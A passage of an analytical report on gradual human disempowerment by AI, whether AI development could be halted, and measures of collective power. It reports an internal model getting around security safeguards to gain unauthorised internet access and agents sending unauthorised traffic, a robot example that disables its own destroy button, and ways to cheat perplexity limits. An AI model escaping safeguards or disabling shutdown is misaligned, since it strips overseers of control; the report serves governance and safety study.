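These cases prove that some large changes were reachable, but not that every large change is, because they don't include the changes people wanted and could not bring about. The courts and state governments that took up the case against nuclear power were also able to do their own work without reactors. A regulator that relied on AI to read documents and draft rules would be less independent of the AI industry it was supposed to restrain.

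### What people can refuse to do

Kulveit and colleagues give a reason to think the input limit itself could fall. Labour has received about 60% of US national income for over a century, and firms and governments have needed people's cooperation for nearly everything they do. People can therefore press for change by refusing to work, pay taxes or follow orders, but each refusal becomes less effective once AI can do the job instead.

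Suppose a firm makes $100 million worth of goods a month and grants any demand that costs less than a month's strike. A strike can cost it up to $90 million if its employees do 90% of the work, but only up to $10 million if AI does 90%. The employees can win an extra $50 million only if the firm still depends on them, but they can win an extra $1 million either way, so a study of small pay demands would find no change.

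Kulveit and colleagues apply the same reasoning to states. They cite the historian Charles Tilly, who argued that rulers developed more inclusive institutions because they relied on citizens for labour, taxes and military service. Police and soldiers can also refuse to fire on a crowd, and they may stage a coup if the government mistreats the population they come from. Automated surveillance and weapons would weaken both checks and could make revolution impractical as a last resort.

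The closest comparison is with *rentier states*, which get most of their income from sources such as oil and depend less on taxing their citizens. Such a state can buy the loyalty of elites and the army, and citizens who pay no tax tend to take less part in politics. Kulveit and colleagues fear that the same would happen in states funded by AI profits. The comparison is suggestive, but oil money does not always have this effect. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so the institutions a country has when the money arrives may matter a great deal.

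Kulveit and colleagues think elections could continue while politicians rely increasingly on AI for advice on which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the existing law is. Voters could then still influence how a government spends its AI revenue, but they would have little to bargain with if it ignored them on a larger issue.

### Competition

Competition mainly affects the drift. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms that insist on close human oversight to lose business to firms that let AI decide more. Training a person takes years, while a company can copy a trained AI model for the cost of the computers to run it. Employers must also meet minimum wage and safety rules and pay social security contributions for human workers, and few comparable costs apply to AI. States face similar pressure from military and economic rivals.

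Kulveit and colleagues cite Allan Dafoe's argument that competition can constrain a whole society even when each of its members can temporarily make uncompetitive choices. For example, a law firm that keeps a human reviewer on every contract this year shows that one firm can make that choice, but not that the whole profession could do so for decades.

The same pressure helps explain why small restrictions may work when large ones fail. Kulveit and colleagues point out that the more value a restriction sacrifices, the more people stand to gain by getting around it. Few companies would move abroad to avoid a rule that cost them 0.1% of revenue, but many might if it cost them 30%. If only some countries gave up the benefits of AI, the strongest economies might become those whose people had the least influence.

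The table separates these effects. The last column gives examples of small adjustments that could still succeed.

| Change | Main effect | Small adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| AI can replace people on strike | Lowers the input limit | A modest pay rise |
| The state lives on AI profits | Lowers the input limit | A change in how it spends them |
| AI replaces police and soldiers | Lowers the input limit | A better complaints procedure |
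| Competitors delegate more to AI | Speeds the drift | A reporting rule that costs firms little |
| People stop learning the work AI does | Makes full withdrawal slower | Some overtime by the remaining staff |

In the runaway model, if the largest possible effort were halved or the growth rate doubled, recovery would become impossible beyond 0.25 rather than 0.5. In both cases, a little extra effort would still achieve at least as much in a year as before.

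Drift could also look favourable until late. In a simple illustration in *Gradual Disempowerment*, inspired by the economists Korinek and Suh, wages rise during the early stages of automation, even as the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks, and then collapse before AI can do every task.

### When one part of society is supposed to correct another

Kulveit and colleagues argue that voters might not be able to use the state to correct an economy that stopped serving people, because influence between institutions works in both directions. Tobacco companies spent decades using their profits to shape government policy and public attitudes. AI companies could do the same, and any laws they won would increase the profits they could spend on the next campaign. This would speed the economy's drift away from serving people and weaken the opposition to it.

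Even a successful correction can shift the problem elsewhere, because a policy that responds to what the public wants can also reduce what the public can do later. For example, if AI takes most jobs, people might vote for the state to tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. Citizens would then receive money from the state instead of funding it, so they could no longer threaten to withhold taxes, and the state could threaten to withhold their income.

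Cultural drift has been limited because beliefs and practices that badly damaged the communities holding them tended to disappear along with those communities. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of critical notes on the argument, calls this a great point and accepts that the limit would disappear once AI made human labour obsolete. Kulveit and colleagues see a minor early example in "Sydney", an emotionally volatile persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Posts and news stories about Sydney became training data for later models, and a few lines of prompting can now bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies.

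### People who own the machines

The economic part of the argument has drawn more criticism. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that people would stop earning wages but calls the case for economic disempowerment "unconvincing as stated". Critics in the paper's forum discussions expect people to keep owning the companies that use AI, collecting the profits and deciding how to spend them. An owner who saved at the same rate as everyone else, and whose AI invested equally well, would keep the same share of total wealth without coordinating with anyone.

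Kulveit and colleagues cite the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who doubts that ownership is enough when technology changes quickly. England's landed aristocracy began the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. One of the paper's co-authors added in the discussion that shareholders often know little about what their companies do. A chief executive who finds a harmful practice can close the department responsible, but cannot easily end the practice if every competitor relies on it.

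Ownership would protect the reach of owners, but not necessarily that of everyone else. Several critics think the more likely danger is that power becomes concentrated in a few people's hands. A few large shareholders might then be able to stop AI development when the rest of the population could not. In that case, "humanity" would have kept control, but in a sense that most people would find unsatisfactory.

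### Could a supermajority switch off a data centre?

In an online discussion of gradual disempowerment, one commenter suggested that full control would mean that anything humanity unanimously chose would happen, and argued that people already lack much weaker forms of control. If most citizens of a liberal democracy wanted a company to turn off a data centre and stop running a particular AI model, legal protections and procedures would prevent them from reliably getting their way. Even a supermajority could not be sure of succeeding, and certainly not quickly. The commenter thought critics could reasonably say that none of this was new, since companies broke laws and a few people held most of the power before AI played much part.

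Another commenter replied that a supermajority could do such things fairly reliably if it cared enough. In the United States, it would give Congress a strong reason to pass a law. The president would probably belong to it too, and the law might pass even without the president's support. Supermajorities do fail when they leave out powerful people, but this commenter saw that as unequal power among humans, not a loss of power by humans as a whole. The first commenter answered that the advantage could pass quickly from powerful people to superintelligent AI, and that most people would have lost control either way.

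Much of this disagreement disappears once the time horizon and the permitted actions are fixed. Two-thirds of both houses of Congress can override a president's veto. With the agreement of three-quarters of the states, they can also change the Constitution, including the protections that a company might rely on in court. A determined supermajority could therefore do a great deal in several years but might achieve nothing in a month. The outcome sought also matters, since closing one data centre is easier than stopping a model that the company may be able to run in another country.

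Kulveit and colleagues claim that the limits on a society's reach could become tighter. The first commenter is probably right that such limits predate AI, but this is consistent with their claim. If a supermajority needs five years to stop something today and would need fifteen after another decade of dependence on AI, its reach will have shrunk even though it was never unlimited.

### Advisers who see the loss coming

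Perhaps the most serious objection to the idea of gradual disempowerment is that people would see it coming. A critic in the forum discussion of the paper assumes engineers have learned to make AI systems that faithfully serve their users. People could then ask these systems what would happen under different laws or forms of government. If the systems predicted that everyone would lose power, people would choose something else. The critic thinks shareholders, board members and politicians would at least protect their own positions, even if some coordination problems remained.

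Small adjustments give little warning of a threshold, but an adviser that understood why a society was becoming dependent could identify a point of no return that nobody could have found by studying past responses. People would still have to ask for its advice and take it. One participant mentioned Hugo Chávez, who could have consulted the world's best economists about price controls in Venezuela and still introduced the controls. Another imagined an adviser that recognised that the government needed radical reform but refused to help because the reform would be illegal.

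Even good advice might not be enough in a race. A participant who expects intense competition described two teams, A and B, each with its own AI. The people in A ask their AI to make the team as powerful as possible by the end of the week. The people in B ask for the same, but only if they are sure to remain in charge. Whichever team is more powerful at the end of the week survives. The participant predicts that A will survive, but that the people in A will no longer be running it.

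Whether both teams can survive, as the critic asked, depends on whether the larger one takes everything. Suppose they start with equal wealth, and B's caution lowers its growth by one percentage point, so that B grows by 4% a year and A by 5%. After fifty years they will still be fairly close, with B holding 38% of their combined wealth. But if the larger team takes everything at the end of the first year, the same percentage point destroys B. Wars and some markets for technology may resemble the second case, but in most of the economy a slightly less efficient firm can survive for a long time.

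One of the paper's co-authors conceded that AI systems that faithfully served their users might be enough to prevent the problem. The co-author thinks this depends mainly on how hard it is for people to coordinate. Good advice may be enough if coordination is easy, but if it is hard, people could "walk into a trap with eyes wide open".

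## Halting AI as a test case

Someone who says AI can't be stopped might have any of four outcomes in mind, which differ in who would have to act and what would keep running.

| Target | Who would have to act | What would continue |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawing a named model | The company that runs it, or a government with power over that company | Every other model, and all development |
| A halt by one company or country | That company, or that country's government | Development everywhere else |
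| A worldwide halt | Every company and government able to develop more capable models | The use of existing models |
| A reversal | Those companies and governments, plus everyone who uses a model or holds a copy | Work that never came to depend on AI |

Withdrawing a named model is a very small reversal. It is much easier than a full reversal because users such as the benefits office can switch to a competitor's model instead of training staff to do the work.

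A law that halts AI development can also reverse it, depending on how the law defines the systems it bans. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a US law to pause advanced AI development and permanently ban superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence to include any system that matches human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. If a regulator decided that a model already in use met this definition, the bill would require the model to be destroyed.

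### Two models withdrawn in June

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order asking AI companies to give the government access to their most advanced models for up to thirty days before release. According to the Al Habtoor Research Centre, the order stated that it created no licensing requirement. But ten days later, PYMNTS reports, the administration imposed export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the most advanced models of the American company Anthropic. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the controls as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5, but they forced Anthropic to withdraw both models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

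This is evidence of reach, because the US government took two named models out of use with a power it already had. Just Security explains that the executive order could not lawfully have required licensing without an existing statutory power or a new law, and the courts would have blocked an attempt. Export controls gave the government another way to act, so it could force a withdrawal that might have seemed out of reach to someone who knew only the limits on licensing.

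The withdrawal is not evidence of local responsiveness, because officials acted on security fears and nobody has shown that a shift in public opinion influenced them. It is also weak evidence about whether AI can be halted, because the models were gone for 19 days, their users could turn to other models, and Anthropic went on developing new ones. The government had to deal with only one company, which controlled access to both models. The government could not have recalled a model whose weights other people had already copied.

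A second company gave way within two weeks. On 26 June, OpenAI confirmed that under government pressure it would at first release its GPT-5.6 models only to organisations the government had vetted, according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) describes the two cases as confirming an earlier prediction that the voluntary scheme would be compulsory in practice.

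### Delays that companies chose

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks could catch up (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI companies all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. The endorsements are evidence of what the companies' leaders say they want, but not of responsiveness or reach, because endorsing a slower pace does not by itself slow development.

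Two companies later delayed training. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised internet access. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next model. He said no incident had prompted the decision. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports a delay of at least six weeks.

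Anthropic's other research continues during the six-week delay, which greatly reduces its effect. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the delay as postponing dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, only 5 to 7% of the delay's length. Lifland (2026) adds in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that the group thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

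Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model (one more capable than any before it) to research better models. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a law that would set this wait at 60 to 90 days. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how long such waits would delay superintelligence, here meaning AI far more capable than people. Lifland estimates the delay to an earlier milestone, the full automation of AI research.

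| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait for every new model | About 2 weeks | 37 days |
| 60-day wait for every new model | About 2 months | 126 days |

Lifland's two-month figure is for a wait of 60 to 90 days. Gould and Bostock explain that the delays are short because researchers carry on with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse.

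Anthropic's postponement shows that a leading company can delay a training run for a few weeks if its leaders choose to. This is modest evidence of reachability but no evidence that the company responds to the public. A halt by one company would be a much larger step. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely, which implies that he thinks the company is able to stop.

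### Laws that require reports

Lotz notes that the states have so far led AI regulation in the United States. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires them to report such incidents within 72 hours (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026).

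Most American voters say they want mandatory safety standards, so these laws move policy in the direction the public favours. This is only weak evidence of responsiveness without a comparison across states or years. The laws are not evidence that a halt is reachable, because they require companies to disclose their work but not to stop it. They could help bring about a halt later, since a government would need to know about dangerous projects before it could stop them.

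The Sanders and Casar bill would pause advanced AI development in the United States until a new federal agency had written rules for it, with penalties of up to 20 years in prison. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, gave the bill long odds in a Republican-controlled Congress. Democrats take over Congress in January 2027, though the president could still veto the bill. Whether a halt is reachable depends on what Congress could do, not on how likely it is to do it. Congress could pass the bill, so the main open question about a halt in the United States is whether the government could enforce one.

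### What American voters say they want

In a February 2026 survey of US adults, 63% said AI was advancing too quickly, 19% said its pace was about right, 2% said it was too slow and 16% were not sure (Pew Research Center, *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, 2026). Someone who thinks AI is advancing too quickly might want the government to halt it, tax it or do nothing.

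The AI Policy Institute, a polling and research organisation, asked 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June to choose between policies two at a time. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) gives these results:

| Choice | Result |
|---|---|
| Mandatory safety standards or no regulation | Standards, 78% to 8% |
| Mandatory safety standards or a ban | Standards, 66% to 21% |
| A ban or no regulation | Ban, 63% to 17% |

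The temporary ban would have barred systems more powerful than today's until research proved them safe, so it was a halt rather than a reversal. Most of these voters therefore preferred a halt to no regulation, but most also preferred mandatory standards to a halt. The AI Policy Institute interprets the support for a ban mainly as a rejection of having no rules.

Support for stopping appears much stronger in other questions from the survey. In one, 82% of respondents agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control over it. If no company can demonstrate control, that policy would halt development before AI became smarter than humans. But people tend to agree with statements that pollsters read to them, and this statement came with no alternative. The forced-choice questions are probably a better guide to what voters would support in practice.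 Even in those questions, many respondents may have chosen standards because the survey described them as preventing AI from evading human control, which is also much of the purpose of a halt.

American voters' first choice is something other than a halt, so we can't infer from the lack of one that they tried to get it and failed. They might change their minds after a disaster, and reach concerns what they could bring about if they did. The survey covers only the United States, and a worldwide halt would also depend on what people and governments want in China and elsewhere.

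### Undesirable or infeasible

In his November essay, Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and he thinks building it safely is possible. The last two are reasons not to want a halt, but they have no bearing on whether one is feasible. The worry about authoritarian states is a reason to oppose a halt that leaves them out, but not one that they joined and kept to.

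A week later, Amodei said he would support a pause if it were a verifiable global freeze that included China (Betz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*). He put the chances of this at "very low" but added that "we should try" (International Business Times, 2026, *Top AI Companies Keep Urging Caution With Its Development*). A worldwide halt could be within reach even if his estimate is right, since governments may be able to bring one about but be unlikely to try.

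### The argument that a worldwide halt is out of reach

Arguments that a worldwide halt is impossible usually combine four claims: no company or country can stop the others, any that stopped alone would lose too much, nobody could check whether everyone had stopped, and it will be too late by the time anyone solves these problems.

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) accepts that each company can slow its own work but "none can slow the others", and that the same holds for countries. This is right about companies, but a government can stop every company on its territory. The claim also covers only what each actor can do alone. As the example of the two countries showed, a halt that neither side can impose may still be within reach if both act together. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) argues that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable, because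 regulation changes which uses of a technology are profitable, and that society should not leave the pace to the companies.

Countries that control the supply chain for AI chips can also limit what other countries train. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, point out that training advanced AI takes many specialised chips, which only a few companies can make. The countries in control would lose some of this control if others learned to make the chips.

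Plenty of evidence suggests that stopping alone harms whoever does it. Rosenbacke and colleagues expect that a company that paused while others continued could lose years of work and its place at the frontier, without making the world safer. They cite an estimate that Anthropic agreed to buy up to $517 billion of computing power in the eleven months to August 2026. RANE warns that even June's restrictions on releasing models risked giving Chinese competitors a victory.

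But companies can still stop when the cost is high, even if they are less likely to. The cost would also fall if others stopped at the same time. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest a contract whose limits on training would take effect only once a set number of companies had signed, much as many treaties bind nobody until enough countries have ratified them. Investors may also mind a short delay less than companies fear. Parekh notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day it announced its postponement and waiting period. It is unclear how investors would react to a halt lasting years.

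The claim that nobody could check is true at present, because no international system for monitoring AI development exists, but people could build one. Barnett and Scher argue that large numbers of AI chips are easy to detect and count, and that inspectors could visit data centres or monitor their power use. Rosenbacke and colleagues recall that in 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to let each other's inspectors onto their missile sites. Companies could also stop for a while without monitoring, but the halt would probably not last without assurance that they had all stopped, which monitoring would provide.

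It is less clear what inspectors should measure. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed common limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Lower perplexity usually means a more capable model, so companies would agree not to go below a set score. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, support the idea but warn that companies could cheat. For example, a developer could train an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z. It would predict ordinary text badly and so appear to respect the limit.

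Barnett and Scher argue that monitoring might fail in a few years even if it would work today. Better methods may greatly reduce the number of chips that dangerous training requires, and companies may learn to spread a training run across many sites.

Time could also run out because AI starts to do the research itself. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that in 2027 AI will probably become so good at AI research that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There’s No Time* that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause until alignment and security are much better.

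Lifland and colleagues' forecast assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, so it describes how AI development would drift without one, not what people could do to change its course. The arrival of automated researchers would be a point of no return only if it created a barrier to a halt, such as training that needs too few chips for inspectors to find.

The claim about time also needs an estimate of how long a halt would take to arrange. Suppose a monitoring system takes 24 months to build and companies then need 3 months to stop. If a halt becomes impossible in 24 months, people who start today will finish 3 months too late. Pushing that deadline back by 4 months, roughly the delay Gould and Bostock estimate for a 60-day waiting period, would give them enough time. If a halt becomes impossible in 12 months, the same delay would not be enough.

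A halt in the United States alone might gain more time, but only about as much as its lead over China. Lifland thinks that making superintelligence safe will take many years and that the American lead is much shorter than that.

### Building the means to stop in advance

Barnett and Scher, who work at the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose that governments build the means to stop AI before deciding whether to use them. This *Off Switch* would be the technical, legal and institutional capacity to shut down dangerous AI projects anywhere in the world. They favour a long worldwide halt, but they recognise that it lacks enough political support and ask mainly that humanity keep the option open. Their halt would be broader than the one defined here because it would also cover the use of dangerous models.

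Such a capacity would enlarge the reachable set by shortening the time between a decision and its effect. Suppose again that monitoring takes 24 months to build and stopping takes 3, and that a halt will become impossible in 36 months. If governments build nothing until they have decided on a halt, they have 9 months to decide. If they start building now, they can wait up to 33 months to decide.

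Much of Barnett and Scher's work is a list of about 400 research questions, because nobody has designed an Off Switch in detail. Governments would need to know where the chips are, how to tell a forbidden training run from ordinary computing, and how long a country that broke the agreement would take to build something dangerous. They would also need laws that let them act and a clear chain of command. One question is whether a US president who wanted to halt AI development tomorrow could do so.

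Barnett and Scher divide a halt into stages. If an emergency prompted the halt, governments would first deal with the immediate danger, such as an AI system that had escaped from its developer. A pause of months or years would follow. If its lead was large enough, the United States might begin this pause alone, to gain time for an agreement and to show that it was serious. A moratorium lasting years or decades would have to be global and to survive changes of government better than the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which the United States left in 2018.

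The withdrawals in June 2026 showed that, even without such preparation, a government can stop the release of a model. But companies could not tell what would lead it to do so. PYMNTS reports that Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, complained that officials had hired no experts and done no preparatory work, and were deciding case by case in an "opaque, almost vibes-based system".

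In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 86% of voters agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed off switch. The question did not specify how the switch would work. Barnett and Scher propose much more than a way to shut down a single system, and they list the political and technical feasibility of a worldwide halt among the assumptions readers may dispute. Building part of the halt system would test the technical assumption, for example through an exercise in which inspectors try to find a secret training run.

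### Who would give the order

Rosenbacke and colleagues distinguish technical control (whether people can stop an AI system) from institutional control (whether identifiable people have the information, authority, independence and time to decide to stop it). In this report's terms, an Off Switch would put a halt in the reachable set, but the halt would stay outside the response range if no institution would ever order it.

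Rosenbacke and colleagues describe, for example, how Switzerland's financial regulator had broad powers over the bank Credit Suisse and had raised concerns about it for years. The regulator never used its strongest powers, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023.

Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that AI companies currently build the systems and decide what to do with them, while independent evaluators can examine the systems and issue warnings but cannot stop anything. They propose that each company publish the name of the person who can stop a training run and state whether anyone has ever used or tested that power. A company could do this immediately and on its own. A contract could then give an outside supervisor the authority to stop certain actions, such as training with more than a set amount of computing power, and a law could later bind companies that refused to sign.

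They also want companies to publish how long each new model took to build and how long an independent team took to check it. These times matter because any delay in recognising a danger adds to the time that a halt would take. In May 2026, for example, OpenAI's engineers noticed that AI agents in its tests were sending unauthorised traffic, but they did not understand how serious this was until an audit in July.

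Barnett and Scher ask what a worldwide capacity to halt AI would require, while Rosenbacke and colleagues begin with steps that one company can take next week. Those steps alone would not make a worldwide halt reachable, and Rosenbacke and colleagues do not ask anyone to slow down. But a government could more easily order a halt if every company had already named someone able to carry it out.

### The case against building or using it

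The most direct objection to using an Off Switch is that a halt would delay the benefits of AI. Amodei hopes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. A halt prompted by a false alarm would cause the same delay for no benefit. Someone who accepts these arguments against a halt could still want the capacity for one in an emergency.

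The danger of abuse, by contrast, is a reason not to build the capacity at all. The James Madison Institute argues that if the White House must approve AI models before release, it controls the companies' revenue and can demand concessions in return for approval. It might first ask for safety measures and later restrict what models may say, as the Chinese government does. Secrecy makes such demands harder to detect. The Trump administration reportedly finished its framework for reviewing advanced models in August but declined to publish it, according to Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026).

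Barnett and Scher accept that central control over computing power carries a major risk of authoritarianism. They think a treaty with the same obligations for every country would reduce that risk. Such a treaty would help stop one country from dominating the others, but it would do less to protect citizens from their own government. Domestic courts and legislatures would therefore need power over the system too.

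The system might also become more intrusive over time. If training methods keep improving during a halt, ordinary computers could eventually be enough for dangerous work, and governments would have to monitor far more of them or restrict research into better methods. In the United States, constitutional protection of free speech would make it hard to stop researchers from publishing their findings.

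Some people who want a halt may have the opposite worry, that the promise of being able to stop later will become a reason to continue now. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and says the driver needs to stop the car, not just slow down. Better brakes would not save a driver who couldn't see the edge in time to use them. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and then try to negotiate a slowdown with China. If the negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume development, but only as fast as the United States needed to keep its lead.

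## Measuring reach as well as responsiveness

Researchers can estimate how policy responds to small shifts in opinion because such shifts happen all the time. Hardly any electorate has wanted anything as drastic as a halt to AI development, so researchers have almost no record of what happens when one does. The only complete test of whether a society could halt AI development would be to carry out the halt. A failed attempt would not prove it impossible, because people might have succeeded with more effort or a better plan.

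A better statistical model does not solve this problem. King and Zeng (2006), in *The Dangers of Extreme Counterfactuals*, give the example of inflation and the approval ratings of US presidents. A researcher could use past data to estimate fairly well how far approval would fall if inflation rose by 2 percentage points. The same equation gives an answer for a rise of 200 points, but no data support it. The margin of error doesn't help much, because researchers calculate it by assuming the equation is right.

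King and Zeng prove that if two models fit equally well at the centre of the data, and their slopes never exceed L₁ and L₂, then their predictions at a distance d from the centre differ by at most about (L₁ + L₂) × d. The further a question is from the data, the more the answer can depend on the choice of model. For example, the country with limited authority and its neighbour differed noticeably only when people wanted a large slowdown.

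If the data contain many cases that match the question exactly, researchers can average them without a model. No such cases exist for a halt. In 2008, critics of King and Zeng proposed less strict tests, which rest on assumptions that researchers cannot check against the data. In *Empirical versus Theoretical Claims about Extreme Counterfactuals*, King and Zeng (2009) accept that their tests may be too cautious if those assumptions hold. Nobody knows enough about how governments respond to extreme opinion to make such assumptions safely.

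### Counting the outcomes people could bring about

In 2005, Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed a measure called *empowerment*. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, define it as the channel capacity between an agent's actions and what its sensors register later. In communication theory, channel capacity is the most information that a line can carry. Here the actions are the message sent, and the later sensor readings are the message received. Empowerment is measured in bits, and one bit is enough to answer one yes-or-no question.

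If each action has only one possible outcome, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of outcomes the agent can bring about and tell apart. Suppose the house held at 19°C has a thermometer that shows whole degrees. Over a day, the household can produce any of 17 readings, from 6 to 22°C, so its empowerment is log₂ 17, about 4.1 bits. Over an hour, it can produce only 18 or 19°C, so its empowerment is 1 bit.

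Empowerment therefore measures the size of the reachable set. It covers what the agent could do, whether or not the agent does it, and does not depend on what anyone currently wants. But it does not measure which outcomes the set contains. A house that could have any temperature from 1 to 17°C would also score 4.1 bits, even though it could never be warm.

Empowerment is also hard to calculate when a system's effects are not proportional to their causes. In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026) use an approximation that treats actions as small disturbances to the path the system would follow by itself and keeps only the linear part of the response. They therefore calculate empowerment from local responsiveness along that path.

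This approximation can hide a threshold. At x = 1, the model with two stable states gets the same approximate score as its look-alike without a threshold, dx/dt = −2(x − 1) + u. Yet with an input limit of 0.4, the first system can reach −1, while the second cannot fall below 0.8. Depending on how researchers calculated it, a figure for empowerment may therefore be an estimate of responsiveness in different units.

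The measure is also difficult to apply to a group. Shah and colleagues calculate each agent's empowerment by treating all the other agents' actions as noise. In one of their simulations, 125 agents, each seeking to increase its own empowerment, split into two bands heading in opposite directions. Treating others' actions as noise suits agents that do not coordinate, but in a society it leaves out most of the collective input. A general strike has a detectable effect on an economy, even though one striker's effect is lost among millions of other people's choices.

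### Counting the goals people could attain

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, start from goals instead of outcomes. They revised their measure in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), where they call it *individual power*:

I = log₂ (C₁^ζ + C₂^ζ + … + C_N^ζ)

Each C is the probability that a person would attain one of N possible goals if they pursued it, reduced somewhat if attaining it would take a long time. The exponent ζ (zeta) is greater than 1, which gives extra weight to goals the person can reliably attain. Heitzig and Potham suggest 2. With that value, someone who can choose between two certain outcomes scores log₂ 2, or 1 bit, while someone who can choose among four options that each work half the time scores log₂ (4 × ¼), or 0 bits.

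The measure counts goals even if nobody holds them, as a measure of reach must. It also accounts for what people know. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, a short forum post, describes an AI that hands someone a remote control to the universe but doesn't explain the buttons. If there are 1,024 buttons and each produces a different outcome, the person's empowerment is 10 bits. But someone who has to press at random has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting any particular outcome, so their individual power is −10 bits.

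The sum can still hide the loss of an important goal. Suppose a public might want any of four things, and consider its chance of getting each one if it tried, now and after ten years of growing dependence on AI:

| Goal | Chance now | Chance in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| A reporting rule for AI companies | 70% | 90% |
| A small tax on data centres | 70% | 90% |
| More human review of benefit claims | 70% | 90% |
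| A halt to AI development | 70% | 0% |
| **Individual power, with ζ = 2** | **0.97 bits** | **1.28 bits** |

The first total is log₂ (4 × 0.49) and the second is log₂ (3 × 0.81). The public's measured power rises by about 0.3 bits even though the public can no longer bring about a halt.

This follows from the rules that Heitzig and Potham chose for the measure. Only the probabilities matter, so a halt counts for no more than a reporting rule. Adding an unattainable goal leaves the total unchanged, so the second column would still total 1.28 bits if the halt were left off the list. Shifting probability from a harder goal to an easier one raises the total. If a halt had a 30% chance and a reporting rule 70%, moving ten percentage points from the halt to the rule would raise the sum inside the logarithm from 0.58 to 0.68.

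These rules are reasonable for Heitzig and Potham's purpose, which was to design an objective for AI systems that do not know what their users want. But one of their own examples shows the same effect. A robot that acts to increase a person's power can disable two buttons, one that pauses the robot and one that destroys it. Under most assumptions, the robot leaves the pause button working but disables the other, because destroying the robot would permanently deprive the person of its help. This gives the person more total power, but they can no longer use the button to destroy the robot.

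One could give important goals more weight. Heitzig and Potham mention weighting each goal by an estimate of how likely people are to hold it, but few people now have a halt as their main goal, so losing that option would barely affect the total. It is simpler to report the chance of attaining each important goal separately, alongside any total.

Such a report has to specify who is pursuing the goal. One person's chance of halting AI development is close to zero in any society, so adding up the power of individuals would not show whether they could halt it together. Heitzig and Potham note that one could instead define a group's collective power by the goals its members could attain jointly. In the two-country example, only the two governments together could guarantee a joint halt in the first year.

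A low chance today may also be temporary. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost both their influence and every realistic means of restoring it. A country that could not enforce a halt this year might be able to after building a monitoring system. Its chance of regaining that ability within, say, ten years should therefore be listed as a separate goal.

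### Large influence with no attainable goal

Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, prove how empowerment and individual power are related. They link the two through *goal revelation*, which is how much an observer who watched events could learn about the goal a person was pursuing. For one human and one robot, they obtain a chain of bounds:

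a floor set by individual power ≤ goal revelation ≤ information passing from the person's actual actions to events ≤ empowerment

If people usually attain their goals, an observer who guesses those goals from what happened will usually be right, so high attainment guarantees high revelation. The second inequality holds because a goal can affect events only through the person's actions. The third holds because empowerment is the maximum over all the ways the person could behave.

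When the goals exclude one another, the floor is

B = log₂ N − h(e) − e × log₂ (N − 1)

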